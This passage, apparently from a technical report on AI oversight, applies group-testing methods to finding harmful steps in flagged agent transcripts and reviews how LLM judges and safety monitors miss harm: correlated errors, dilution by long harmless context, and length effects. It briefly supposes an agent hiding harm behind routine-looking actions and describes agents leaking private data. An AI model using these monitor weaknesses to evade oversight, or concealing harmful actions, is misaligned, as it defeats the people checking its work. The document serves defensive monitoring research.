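Suppose each step is harmful with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the overseer uses Dorfman's pools of *s* steps each. In *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Aldridge and Ellis (2021) derive the average number of tests as follows.

1. Every pool takes one test, which is 1/*s* of a test per step.
2. A pool is negative only if all *s* steps are harmless, which has probability (1 − *q*)ˢ.
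3. Otherwise the pool is positive, and each of its steps needs a test of its own.

The average number of tests per step is therefore

1/*s* + 1 − (1 − *q*)ˢ.

When the share of harmful steps, *q*, is small, this search takes roughly 1/*s* + *qs* tests per step, where *s* is the number of steps in each pool. Larger pools make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when *s* is 1/√*q*, where it is about 2√*q*, so making harmful steps 100 times rarer reduces the number of tests only tenfold.

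The table compares Dorfman's pools with Aldridge's version of Hwang's method, which starts with pools of a fixed size and splits them. The last column is the entropy, *q* log₂(1/*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1/(1 − *q*)), which measures the uncertainty about each step in bits. A test yields at most one bit, so no method can average fewer tests per step than this.

| Prevalence | Dorfman's best pool | Tests per step | Best first pool for splitting | Tests per step | Lower limit |
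|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.063 | 693 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.196 | 69 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 2% | 8 | 0.274 | 34 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.426 | 14 | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.594 | 7 | 0.473 | 0.469 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.821 | 3 | 0.728 | 0.722 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.990 | 2 | 0.888 | 0.881 |

Adaptivity helps most when harmful steps are rare. When 0.1 percent of steps are harmful, Dorfman's pools need more than five times as many tests as splitting, but at 20 percent they need only about an eighth more. An overseer limited to two rounds can still close much of the gap by putting each step in several first-round pools, then individually testing every step whose pools were all positive. At 1 percent, Aldridge and Ellis calculate that such a design needs 0.11 tests per step when each step is in five pools of 63.

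The overseer can also save a smaller number of tests by skipping any whose result is already implied by earlier ones, a rule that *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening* (2021) credits to Ungar. If a pool of five is positive and its first four steps test negative, the fifth must be harmful. At 5 percent prevalence, skipping these tests lowers the average for Dorfman's pools from 0.426 to 0.418 tests per step.

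The formula treats steps as independent, but harmful steps may well come in runs, as when an agent sends several private files one after another. Aldridge and Ellis point out that such clustering can only help Dorfman's method. With four harmful steps among 200 and pools of eight, the search takes 57 tests if the four are in different pools and 33 if they are all in the same one.

### The cutoffs

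Dorfman's pools stop saving tests once the share of harmful steps reaches 1 − (1/3)^(1/3), or about 31 percent. Pools of three are the last to stop saving them, because pools of two are never the best choice.

An adaptive overseer can go a little further by testing steps in pairs. A negative result clears both steps with one test. If the result is positive, the overseer tests the first step. If that step is harmless, the second must be harmful, so two tests have settled both steps. If the first step is harmful, the overseer has learned nothing about the second and returns it to the untested steps.

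On average, this takes 2 − (1 − *q*)² tests and settles 2 − *q* steps. It therefore uses fewer tests than testing each step singly only when *q* is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2 percent. Ungar proved in 1960 that above this share, no adaptive scheme averages fewer tests than testing every step singly.

Aldridge and colleagues explain the cutoff in terms of information. At the cutoff, a pair of steps tests negative as often as a single step tests positive, so the two tests are equally informative. Above it, a pair is so likely to test positive that testing it gives less information than testing one step.

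The savings just below the cutoff are small, about 11 percent of the tests at a prevalence of 30 percent and 4 percent at 35 percent. They disappear at a lower prevalence if the overseer knows the number of harmful steps and wants to limit the number of tests in the worst case instead of on average. The conjecture is that testing pairs then helps only if fewer than a third of the steps are harmful. *On the cut-off point for combinatorial group testing* (1999) supports this conjecture, but the proofs so far show only that single tests are best from about 36.9 percent.

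### Fixed pools when harm is a constant share

Fixed pools can match adaptive search in long transcripts if the number of harmful steps grows much more slowly than the transcript, but not if harmful steps are a constant share of it, however small. Aldridge (2018), in *Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, proved that with fewer fixed tests than steps, the chance of a wrong answer stays above a positive minimum that depends on the share of harmful steps but not on the transcript's length.

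The proof relies on masking. If other harmful steps mask step 80 in every pool it is in, the overseer has to guess whether it is harmful. The better guess is "harmless", which is wrong with probability *q*. In a pool of *w* steps, the others mask step 80 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*w*−1), and the chance that they mask it in all its pools is at least the product of these probabilities. Putting a step in more pools lowers this chance, but it requires more pools or larger ones, and larger pools are more likely to mask a step. With fewer pools than steps, at least one step has a chance of being masked in all its pools that doesn't shrink as the transcript grows.

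The theorem assumes that steps are harmful independently and with the same probability. It also requires that the overseer be able to make the risk of misclassifying even one step as small as desired. Aldridge warns that the unavoidable error might be tiny at prevalences below 10 percent. The formula in the proof gives a lower bound on that error of about one in 2,000 at 10 percent prevalence, but only about one in 10²³ at 1 percent, which is too low to matter to an overseer.

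These minimums count mistakes on only one step, so the true risk can be much higher. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Probabilistic Group Testing in General Sparsity Regimes* (Bay, Price and Scarlett, 2020) shows that if more than *n* ln 2 / log₂ *n* of a transcript's *n* steps are harmful, an overseer who uses a fixed percentage fewer tests than steps will almost certainly make a mistake when the transcript is long enough. That threshold is 18 harmful steps, or 9 percent, for 200 steps, and 3.5 percent for a million. The result describes very long transcripts, so 9 percent is only a rough guide for 200 steps. Below the threshold, fixed pools can still be useful, as with the 56 pools that handled three harmful steps among 512.

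Bay and colleagues also note two ways around the limit. The overseer can use adaptive tests or accept an answer that is wrong about a small share of the steps.

### The expected number after a flag

All these designs depend on the prevalence, and a flag changes it. In a 200-step transcript with a prevalence of 0.1 percent, the average number of harmful steps is 0.2, and about 18 percent of such transcripts contain any. A correct flag rules out the other 82 percent. Dividing 0.2 by 0.18 gives an average of 1.1 harmful steps per flagged transcript. In general, the average after a flag is

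*nq* / (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

| Prevalence in all transcripts | Average harmful steps before a flag | After a flag | Chance of exactly one after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 1% | 2 | 2.31 | 31% |
| 5% | 10 | 10.00 | 0.04% |

When 0.1 percent of all steps are harmful, a flag raises the expected share in that transcript more than fivefold, to 0.55 percent. The best size for Dorfman's pools drops from 32 steps to about 14, and the search takes about 30 tests on average. Halving followed by a test of the remaining steps takes at most nine tests if there is only one harmful step, as there is nine times in ten. When harm is common, a flag hardly changes the estimate, because nearly every transcript contains a harmful step.

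This calculation can be badly wrong if harm is concentrated in a few runs. Suppose one run in 100 contains 20 harmful steps, while the other 99 contain none. The overall prevalence is still 0.1 percent, but a flagged run has 20 harmful steps instead of 1.1. An overseer who has already searched some flagged runs should therefore rely on the number of harmful steps found in those runs, not on the overall prevalence.

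### Counting harmful steps with pools of growing size

Without such experience, the overseer can estimate the number of harmful steps, *k*, with a preliminary round of random pools. If each step joins a pool with probability *p*, the pool is positive with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Aldridge and colleagues describe designs that use this relationship to estimate *k* from the pool results. To check a guess *g*, the overseer sets *p* to 1 − 2^(−1/*g*), so that half the pools would be positive if *k* equalled *g*. If many more than half are positive, *k* is larger than *g*, and if many fewer are, it is smaller. The table shows the chance of a positive verdict in the 200-step run.

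| Guess | Average pool | If 1 step is harmful | If 3 are | If 20 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 steps | 2% | 6% | 35% |
| 16 | 8 steps | 4% | 12% | 58% |
| 8 | 17 steps | 8% | 23% | 82% |
| 4 | 32 steps | 16% | 41% | 97% |
| 2 | 59 steps | 29% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 100 steps | 50% | 88% | Nearly 100% |

If 20 steps are harmful, most pools start to test positive at a pool size between 4 and 8 steps. If three are harmful, this happens between 32 and 59 steps. Testing a few pools of each size is therefore enough to distinguish three harmful steps from 20, but not three from five. Ten pools of about 32 steps give an average of four positives if three steps are harmful and six if five are, and chance can easily shift either count by one or two.

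Once the overseer has a rough estimate of the share of harmful steps, larger pools are better for refining it. *Group testing as a strategy for the epidemiologic monitoring of COVID-19* (2020) calculates that an estimate of prevalence is most precise for a given number of tests when about 80 percent of the pools are positive. At a prevalence of 3 percent, that means pools of 50, which give the same precision as testing steps one at a time, with a twentieth of the tests. Pools of 50 would be a poor choice for finding the harmful steps with Dorfman's method, since four in five would need a second round.

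Counting the harmful steps exactly can take more tests than finding them. Aldridge and colleagues cite Cheng's adaptive counting method, which repeatedly splits a set at random and tests both parts. If the set has one harmful step, one part is always negative, but if it has two or more, both parts are positive at least half the time. With three harmful steps, the method is guaranteed to need at most 96 tests for a two-in-three chance of the right count. Repeated halving finds all three in the 512-step run in at most 30 tests. Counting is therefore mainly useful before a round of fixed pools, whose size depends on *k*, and an approximate count is enough to set that size.

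### Unequal suspicion

Some steps are more suspicious than others even before testing. Sending an email or changing a file's permissions can expose private data, while opening a spreadsheet usually can't. A small model could also give every step a risk score.

*Group Testing with Prior Statistics* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2014) shows how to design the tests when each step has its own probability of being harmful. The lower limit on the number of tests is the sum of the steps' individual entropies. The overseer can get near this limit by choosing each pool so that, given the earlier verdicts, it has about an even chance of being positive. Such a pool might contain five suspicious steps or a hundred ordinary ones.

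Suppose the office run has exactly one harmful step, and the overseer is 80 percent sure that it is one of ten steps that sent or shared something outside the company.

1. The overseer first tests six of those ten steps as a pool, which is positive 48 percent of the time. Splitting the pool then finds the step after 3.7 tests in all, on average.
2. If the first pool is negative, the overseer tests the other four. If they are positive, the search takes four tests in all.
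3. If both pools are negative, the overseer searches the remaining 190 steps by halves, for an average total of 9.7 tests.

The search takes 5.0 tests on average, compared with 7.7 for halving without the scores, but its maximum is 10 tests instead of 8. If the scores are worse than the overseer thinks, the search still finds the harmful step, and it uses fewer tests on average than plain halving as long as the ten steps contain the harmful one at least a third of the time.

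The choice of suspicious steps should match the type of test. The ten suspicious steps include step 137 but not step 52, the copying step that a resumption test would point to.

*The capacity of non-identical adaptive group testing* (Kealy, Johnson and Piechocki, 2014) extends the approach to any number of harmful steps. Its method groups steps with similar probabilities of being harmful into sets, each with about half a harmful step on average, and tests each set. If a set tests positive, the method searches it using the kind of tree that data compression uses to give common symbols short codes, so steps more likely to be harmful take fewer tests to reach. After finding a harmful step, it tests the rest of the set again. Under certain conditions on the probabilities, the number of tests approaches the entropy limit in large problems.

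Both methods also treat the least suspicious steps as harmless without testing them. With 200 steps and a permitted error of 5 percent, the threshold that Li and colleagues use would drop any step whose estimated probability of being harmful is at most one in 8,000. Dropping steps is much riskier than using the scores to order the search, because risk scores are rarely reliable at such small probabilities and an agent trying to hide something would choose actions that look routine. It also saves few tests in an adaptive search, which can clear all of these steps with one negative test.

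### Errors in real transcripts

The most detailed count of errors per step comes from a pilot study of 50 failed runs (1,373 steps) in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026). The runs came from Who&When and a second collection that covers simulated households, online shopping and research questions. Three annotators marked every local error, meaning a step that contradicts the task's instructions, an earlier observation or the agent's own reasoning. A step counted only if all three marked it and cited evidence.

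They found 381 local errors, or 7.6 per run, close to the 7.5 per run in Scout's command-line data. The original datasets had labelled one error in each run as critical (the earliest error that caused the failure). The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 errors. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 were never repaired but affected nothing, such as when an agent miscounted its search results but never used the number.

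Prevalence therefore depends heavily on which errors count.

| Steps counted as positive | Share of steps | Average per run | Best Dorfman cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local errors | 28% | 7.6 | 0.96 tests |
| Critical and persistent errors | 11% | 3.1 | 0.63 tests |
| Critical errors only | 3.6% | 1 | 0.37 tests |

Pooling is nearly useless if every mistake counts as harmful. If only critical errors count, and a test could detect one, halving would need at most five tests in a run of average length, about 27 steps.

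The shares are uncertain. The annotators' kappa was 0.54 for whether a step was an error and 0.38 for what became of the error. Requiring them to be unanimous probably excluded some real errors. Qi and colleagues also found more errors in longer runs.

These numbers are weak evidence about harm. In one airline run, the agent wrongly said that travel insurance waives change fees, and later offered to upgrade only one of two flights, which the airline's rules forbid. Neither error harms anyone in the way the salary email does. For harm caused by honest mistakes, 28 percent is probably closer to a ceiling than to an estimate, because most mistakes are harmless. It doesn't measure deliberate harm, which can happen without any mistake.

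Repaired errors also count differently in a search for harm, because a later correction doesn't undo a leak. Agents repaired 62 percent of non-critical errors, but an overseer can't rule any of these out without checking what the error did before it was repaired.

In HINTBench, which is about harm, roughly one step in ten is risky. That share mostly reflects how its team built the dataset, because they planted most of the errors. Neither source shows how common harmful steps are in real flagged runs.

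The overseer can partly control prevalence by choosing the question the judge answers. The answer to "Does this excerpt contain a mistake?" might be yes for more than a quarter of the steps, which is too many for pooling to help much. The answer to "Did private data leave the company?" may be yes for only one step in 200.

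## Tests that give wrong answers

The counts so far assume that every verdict is correct, but no transcript judge is that reliable. In HINTBench, GPT-5.5 failed to flag about one in seven risky transcripts even when it could read them to the end. An overseer with such a judge needs more tests and a way to combine verdicts so that no single verdict can permanently clear a step.

### False alarms and misses

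A judge can raise a false alarm on a harmless pool or miss a harmful one. Aldridge and colleagues describe several models of when these errors happen:

- **Symmetric noise:** every verdict has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the pool contains.
- **Addition noise:** the judge raises false alarms but never misses, so a negative verdict is always right.
- **Z-channel noise:** the judge misses but never raises false alarms, so a positive verdict is always right.
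- **Dilution noise:** the judge overlooks each harmful step independently. If it overlooks a single harmful step 20 percent of the time, it misses a pool with two of them only 4 percent of the time.

In the dilution model, harmless steps don't affect the verdict. With transcripts, the dilution that matters comes from adding harmless steps to the pool. This breaks an assumption behind most of the theory, that a verdict depends only on how many harmful steps the pool contains. Aldridge and colleagues cite examples in which the assumption fails and no design can keep yielding a fixed amount of information per test as the problem grows.

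### One wrong verdict in a search by halves

In the 512-step run, where steps 137, 300 and 451 are harmful, the search by halves checks steps 137 to 140 in its seventh test. Suppose the judge misses step 137. The overseer clears those four steps and keeps steps 141 to 144, which are all harmless. The judge then correctly returns negative verdicts on steps 141 to 142 and on step 143, so the overseer names step 144 as harmful by elimination, without testing it on its own.

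A false alarm causes a similar error. If the judge wrongly calls steps 1 to 128 harmful, the overseer searches them, gets seven correct negatives in a row and names step 128 as harmful. A run of negatives like this after a positive is a warning sign, but plain halving doesn't use it.

When a transcript has only one harmful step, halving finds it only if every verdict is right. The 200-step run took eight verdicts. If each verdict is right 90 percent of the time, the chance that all eight are right is 43 percent. The full search of the 512-step run took 29 verdicts, and at the same accuracy the chance that all of them are right is under 5 percent.

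### The information in an unreliable verdict

A reliable verdict gives up to one bit of information. Under symmetric noise, a verdict that is wrong with probability *ρ* gives at most 1 − *h*(*ρ*) bits, which is zero when *ρ* = 1/2 and the verdict is no better than a coin toss. Here *h*(*ρ*) is the entropy formula used earlier for prevalence, with *ρ* in place of *q*.

If 10 percent of verdicts are wrong, *h* is 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits per verdict. Finding three harmful steps among 512 takes 24.4 bits, so the search needs at least about 46 tests (24.4 / 0.53).

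| Share of wrong verdicts | Bits per verdict, at most | Tests for the 512-step run, at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 25 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 27 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 35 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 46 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 88 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 206 |

According to Aldridge and colleagues, this limit applies to both adaptive and fixed designs. For very long transcripts, the best designs reach the limit if harmful steps are rare enough, but not if the number of harmful steps grows almost as fast as the transcript's length.

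Fewer tests are needed when the judge makes only one kind of error. If it misses 10 percent of harmful pools but never raises a false alarm, a verdict can give 0.76 bits, and the minimum drops to about 32 tests. The minimum is the same if the judge makes only false alarms at that rate, but the two cases call for different decoders. COMP still works with only false alarms because it relies on negative verdicts, which are then always correct. A false-alarm rate of 10 percent raises the number of tests COMP needs by about 11 percent.

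### Halving with probabilities

An overseer can make a search by halves tolerate errors by giving each step a probability of being harmful instead of clearing it outright. Suppose that exactly one of eight steps is harmful and that the judge is right 90 percent of the time. Each step starts at 12.5 percent. The overseer then repeats three actions:

1. Test a pool whose steps have probabilities adding up to about one half.
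2. If the verdict is positive, multiply the probability of each step in the pool by 0.9 and of each step outside it by 0.1. If it is negative, do the reverse.
3. Divide all the probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose step 6 is harmful, and the first verdict, on steps 1 to 4, is a false alarm. The probability for each of steps 1 to 4 goes from 0.125 to 0.1125, and the probability for each of steps 5 to 8 goes from 0.125 to 0.0125. The eight values add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives 22.5 percent for each of steps 1 to 4 and 2.5 percent for each of steps 5 to 8.

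Plain halving would now test only steps 1 to 4. But steps 3 to 6 also make up exactly half of the probability (22.5 + 22.5 + 2.5 + 2.5), and a pool of those four steps keeps step 6 in the search. The judge correctly calls it positive. Steps 3 and 4 rise to 40.5 percent each, and step 6 rises to 4.5 percent. The whole search goes like this:

| Test | Pool | Chance that the pool is harmful | Verdict | Most likely afterwards | Step 6 afterwards |
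|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 50% | Positive (wrong) | Steps 1 to 4, 22.5% each | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3–6 | 50% | Positive | Steps 3 and 4, 40.5% each | 4.5% |
| 3 | 4–7 | 50% | Positive | Step 4, 72.9% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | Negative | Steps 3 to 6, 23.0% each | 23.0% |
| 5 | 5–8 | 49% | Positive | Steps 5 and 6, 42.2% each | 42.2% |
| 6 | 3–5 | 52% | Negative | Step 6, 77.9% | 77.9% |
| 7 | 6 | 78% | Positive | Step 6, 96.9% | 96.9% |

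An overseer who stops at 95 percent needs seven tests, compared with four if there had been no false alarm. With the same false alarm, plain halving would have used only three tests but ended at step 4, which is the wrong step. The overseer could also run plain halving and take the majority of three verdicts at every stage. This needs up to nine tests and finds the right step 92 percent of the time if the errors are independent.

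The same method works for several harmful steps if the overseer gives a probability to each possible set of steps. The 512-step run has about 22 million sets of three, and a computer can update all their probabilities after every verdict. The overseer should also keep a probability for "no harmful steps", because the flag may be a false alarm. If 2 percent of transcripts contain harm and the judge is right 90 percent of the time, only 16 percent of the flags are correct. The 2 percent is roughly the rate of severe cases that Transluce found for each behaviour.

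### Decoding fixed pools when some verdicts are wrong

A wrong verdict is harder to notice when the overseer has fixed all the pools in advance. In the ten-step matrix from earlier, steps 4 and 9 are harmful, and step 4 is in pools A and B. Suppose the judge misses step 4 in pool A. COMP then clears step 4 because it is in a negative pool. Pool B contains steps 3, 4 and 6, and with steps 3 and 4 cleared, DD concludes that step 6 must be harmful. Both decoders now name steps 6 and 9 instead of 4 and 9. The overseer can't detect the error from the verdicts, because steps 6 and 9 would explain all six.

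To survive errors, a design has to put each step in many pools and a decoder has to weigh them together. Aldridge and colleagues describe four ways of doing this:

- **Noisy COMP** looks at the share of a step's pools that are positive, and names the step if the share is close to what a harmful step would produce.
- **Noisy DD** first lists as suspects the steps that are in few negative pools. It then names each suspect that is the only one in enough positive pools.
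- **Linear programming** looks for a small set of steps that explains most of the verdicts, with a penalty for each verdict it has to treat as wrong.
- **Belief propagation** estimates each step's probability from the verdicts on its pools, taking into account how likely the other steps in those pools are to be harmful. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

Noisy COMP is the easiest decoder to analyze for the 512-step run. Suppose the overseer puts every step in 50 of 242 pools, so that about half of the pools contain no harmful step. With 10 percent of verdicts wrong, a harmful step's pools are positive 90 percent of the time and a harmless step's pools about 50 percent of the time. If the overseer labels a step harmful when at least 39 of its pools are positive, the chance of any mistake is about 3 percent. But 242 pools is more than five times the minimum of 46, mainly because this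 decoder scores each step separately, without checking whether another step already explains its positive pools.

Aldridge and colleagues compared these decoders in simulations with 500 items, 10 of them defective, and 5 percent of verdicts wrong. Belief propagation needed the fewest tests, followed closely by linear programming. Noisy DD needed considerably more, and noisy COMP needed the most. The two best decoders have the least theory about when they will work.

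### Why asking again may not help

The simplest way to handle an unreliable judge is to repeat each test and take the majority verdict. If the errors are independent and each verdict is right 90 percent of the time, the majority of three verdicts is right 97 percent of the time, and the majority of five is right 99 percent of the time.

A language model's errors often aren't independent. If the judge overlooks step 137 because it assumes that accountants are allowed to see salaries, it will probably overlook the step on every repeat. The probability method has the same weakness because it counts each negative as new evidence, and so gives step 137 a lower and lower probability of being harmful.

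Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares asking one model repeatedly with asking different models. The team planted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions in real coding sessions, and had 16 models rate the severity of 2,904 transcripts from 1 to 10. For most models, averaging repeated scores barely improved accuracy, because averaging removes random variation but not a consistent bias. The strongest models gave nearly the same score every time, so they gained little from repeats. A second call to a different model was almost always a better use of the money.

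Different judges can still share mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges give about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Cleverer ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

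Some of those disagreements with the annotators may reflect ambiguous sentences, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. They also measured which changes make errors more independent:

- **Prompt style:** on their main dataset, two judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors than two with different styles, so changing the style gained nothing.
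- **Developer:** GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.
- **Strength:** strong and weak models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

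More independent panels didn't always give better verdicts. The majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel of eleven. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict a majority's accuracy.

Changing what the judge looks for may help more than changing the prompt's style. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models on conversations in which an assistant had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The models averaged 59 percent on these cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they were told to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average rose to 84 percent. The instruction made no difference when the conversation contained no sign of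 the leak.

For the office run, this suggests asking "Did any file with personal data go to someone outside the company?" instead of asking again whether the excerpt is harmful. Changing the pool can also help if the judge missed step 137 because of the steps around it. But if the judge considers the email acceptable whichever steps surround it, every pool will come back negative, and only a different question or a different judge can find it.

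### How far to trust a positive verdict

When harmful steps are rare, most positive verdicts on single steps are false alarms. Suppose the overseer tests each of the 200 office steps once, with a judge that is right 90 percent of the time. The judge will probably catch step 137, but it will also raise about 20 false alarms among the other 199 steps, so a positive verdict has only a 4.3 percent chance of being right. A larger pool is more likely to contain the harmful step, so a positive verdict on it is more likely to be right.

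| Steps in the pool | Chance of harm before the test | After one positive verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 90% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 5% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.3% |

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 judge online comments one at a time. When half of the comments were toxic, 76 percent of the comments it flagged were toxic. On the full collection, where 11 percent were toxic, only 28 percent of the flagged comments were. The model caught 98 percent of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 30 percent of the others both times, so the difference came from the lower prevalence of toxic comments.

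Four independent positive verdicts, with no negatives, are needed to raise the probability that a single office step is harmful from 0.5 to 97 percent. A search provides some of this evidence as it narrows down the suspect steps, but the step it names still needs a final check. If plain halving names the right step 43 percent of the time, one more positive verdict from testing that step by itself raises the probability to 87 percent, and a second independent one raises it to 98 percent.

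The final check should differ from the earlier tests so that it doesn't repeat their mistakes. Few suspects remain, so the overseer can put more effort into checking each one. For step 137, a person could open the attachments and compare the recipient's address with the company's directory. The final check guards against blaming harmless steps, but it can't find a harmful step that the search has already cleared. To find such a step, the overseer has to have a different judge recheck the cleared steps.

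### Errors that depend on length and content

The calculations above use one error rate for every pool, but a judge's error rate depends on the pool's content and length. Two of Apollo Research's examples show the effect of content. In one, an agent that only had to fix a bug also ran a full production process, which changed live data. The reference severity was 8, and Apollo Research reports scores from seven models ranging from 2 to 7. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference severity was 2, but one model scored it 1 and another 8. With a cutoff of 7, GPT-5.5 would catch the first case but raise a false alarm on the second, while Claude Opus 4.8 would miss the first and correctly pass the second.

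Apollo Research chose these cases to show how models differ, so they don't measure error rates. Across the whole dataset, the models scored unauthorised deletions most accurately, and most models did worst on ignored instructions. The reference scores come from a pipeline of several models that were told what the team had planted, so the scores may favour judges that resemble those models.

The effect of length is clearest in experiments that keep the harmful text the same and add harmless text around it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless comments in numbered lists and asked three small open models for the numbers of the harmful ones. As the researchers added harmless comments, the models missed more of the harmful ones. The models did best when the harmful comments came early in the list and when the harm was explicit. They often listed about the right number of comments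 but chose the wrong ones. The comments were unrelated to each other, unlike the steps of a transcript.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested much longer texts and added a control. They placed unsafe passages among harmless Wikipedia text and ran 15 safety classifiers (models trained to label text as safe or unsafe). The table gives the classifiers' average results.

| Length of the text in words | Unsafe passages caught |
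|---|---|
| 256 | 73% |
| 1,024 | 61% |
| 4,096 | 44% |
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 32,768 | 23% |

The rate of false alarms barely changed on average. As a control, Chen and colleagues repeated the unsafe passage to reach the same lengths without harmless filler. The share of unsafe passages caught fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points in the matching test with filler, so most of the loss comes from dilution rather than length. Classifiers varied widely. One caught 84 percent of the passages in the shortest texts and 69 percent in the longest, while another fell from 86 percent to almost none.

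These classifiers learned mainly from short texts, but more capable judges also get worse as transcripts get longer. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that three frontier models missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

Length can also make a judge too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors* (2026), standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than harmful ones once the text exceeded 30,000 tokens. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that monitors reviewing more planned actions at once rejected more of them without getting better at telling bad ones from good ones.

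### The largest useful pool

With a perfect judge, the best first pool for finding one harmful step is half the transcript. Dilution makes the best pool smaller, and an overseer can calculate by how much from the judge's error rates at each length. The table shows this calculation for two of the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested, assuming one harmful step among 200 and 375 words (about 500 tokens) per step. It gives the average information from the first verdict, in bits.

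| Steps in the pool | Perfect judge | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 44 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 87 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

With Qwen3Guard-Gen, going from 44 steps to 87 nearly halves the information gained, because the classifier catches only a third of unsafe passages at the longer length. Dilution affects GPT-OSS-SafeGuard less, but reading twice as much text still yields no more information. If the main concern is how much text must be read, pools of 11 steps are the best of the three sizes for both classifiers, since they give the most bits per word.

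Very small pools also have a drawback, because they require more tests and each test can raise a false alarm. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, splitting the office run into 20 pools of ten steps flags an average of about two harmless pools, along with the one harmful pool.

Dilution matters most at the start of a search, because only a large pool then has an even chance of containing the harmful step. Later, a few suspicious steps can make up half of the probability, so a small pool is enough. With Qwen3Guard-Gen, a pool of three steps at that stage gives 0.37 bits of information, about twice as much as the best first pool. An overseer could therefore begin with several medium-sized pools and switch to halving with probabilities once one stretch stands out.

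Any context the judge reads alongside the pool may dilute the harm as well. If the overseer asks about steps 101 to 110 but shows the judge the whole transcript, the pool is small, but the judge still reads 75,000 words. A short header with the user's instructions and permissions adds much less text. The overseer can measure the effect by planting a known harmful step in harmless transcripts, then counting the judge's misses and false alarms at several pool sizes, with and without the extra context.

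## Steps that depend on earlier steps

Most of the designs so far let the overseer pool steps in any combination, as a laboratory can with blood samples. But steps come in order and use earlier results, so leaving some out can hide the harm. For example, replaying step 137 without step 52 leaks nothing.

The simplest precaution is to test only windows, which are unbroken stretches of steps such as 131 to 140. A stricter precaution is to test only opening segments, which are windows that start at step 1, so that every step is tested together with all the steps before it.

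### Windows

*Optimal Group Testing Strategies with Interval Queries* (Cicalese, Damaschke and Vaccaro, 2005) gives the number of tests a search needs if every pool is a window. Their application was genetics, where one laboratory test can show whether a gene has a splice site anywhere between two chosen positions.

An overseer who sees each verdict before choosing the next pool loses nothing by testing only windows. Every pool in the earlier searches by halves and in the example of Hwang's method was already a window.

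Fixed windows require far more tests than freely chosen pools. To tell whether step 80 or step 81 is the harmful one, the overseer needs a window that contains one but not the other, so it must begin or end between them. The 200-step run has 199 such gaps and each window has only two ends, so the overseer needs at least 100 windows even if only one step is harmful, compared with eight freely chosen pools. The windows can be very short, covering steps 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on.

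A few rounds remove most of this cost. The table applies the formula of Cicalese and colleagues to one harmful step among 200.

| Rounds | Tests with windows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |

In the four-round search, the overseer tests two overlapping windows at a time, starting with steps 1 to 100 and steps 51 to 150. If only the first is positive, the harmful step is among steps 1 to 50. If both are positive, it is among steps 51 to 100. If only the second is positive, it is among steps 101 to 150, and if neither is, it comes after step 150. Each round narrows the search to a quarter of the remaining steps, so the search uses the same total number of tests as halving in half as many rounds.

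If two or more steps may be harmful, fixed windows save no tests. When step 80 is harmful, only windows that start at step 81 can show whether step 81 is harmful too. The same is true of every other step, so a fixed design needs as many windows as there are steps. The 512-step run would need 512 tests, compared with 56 for freely chosen pools.

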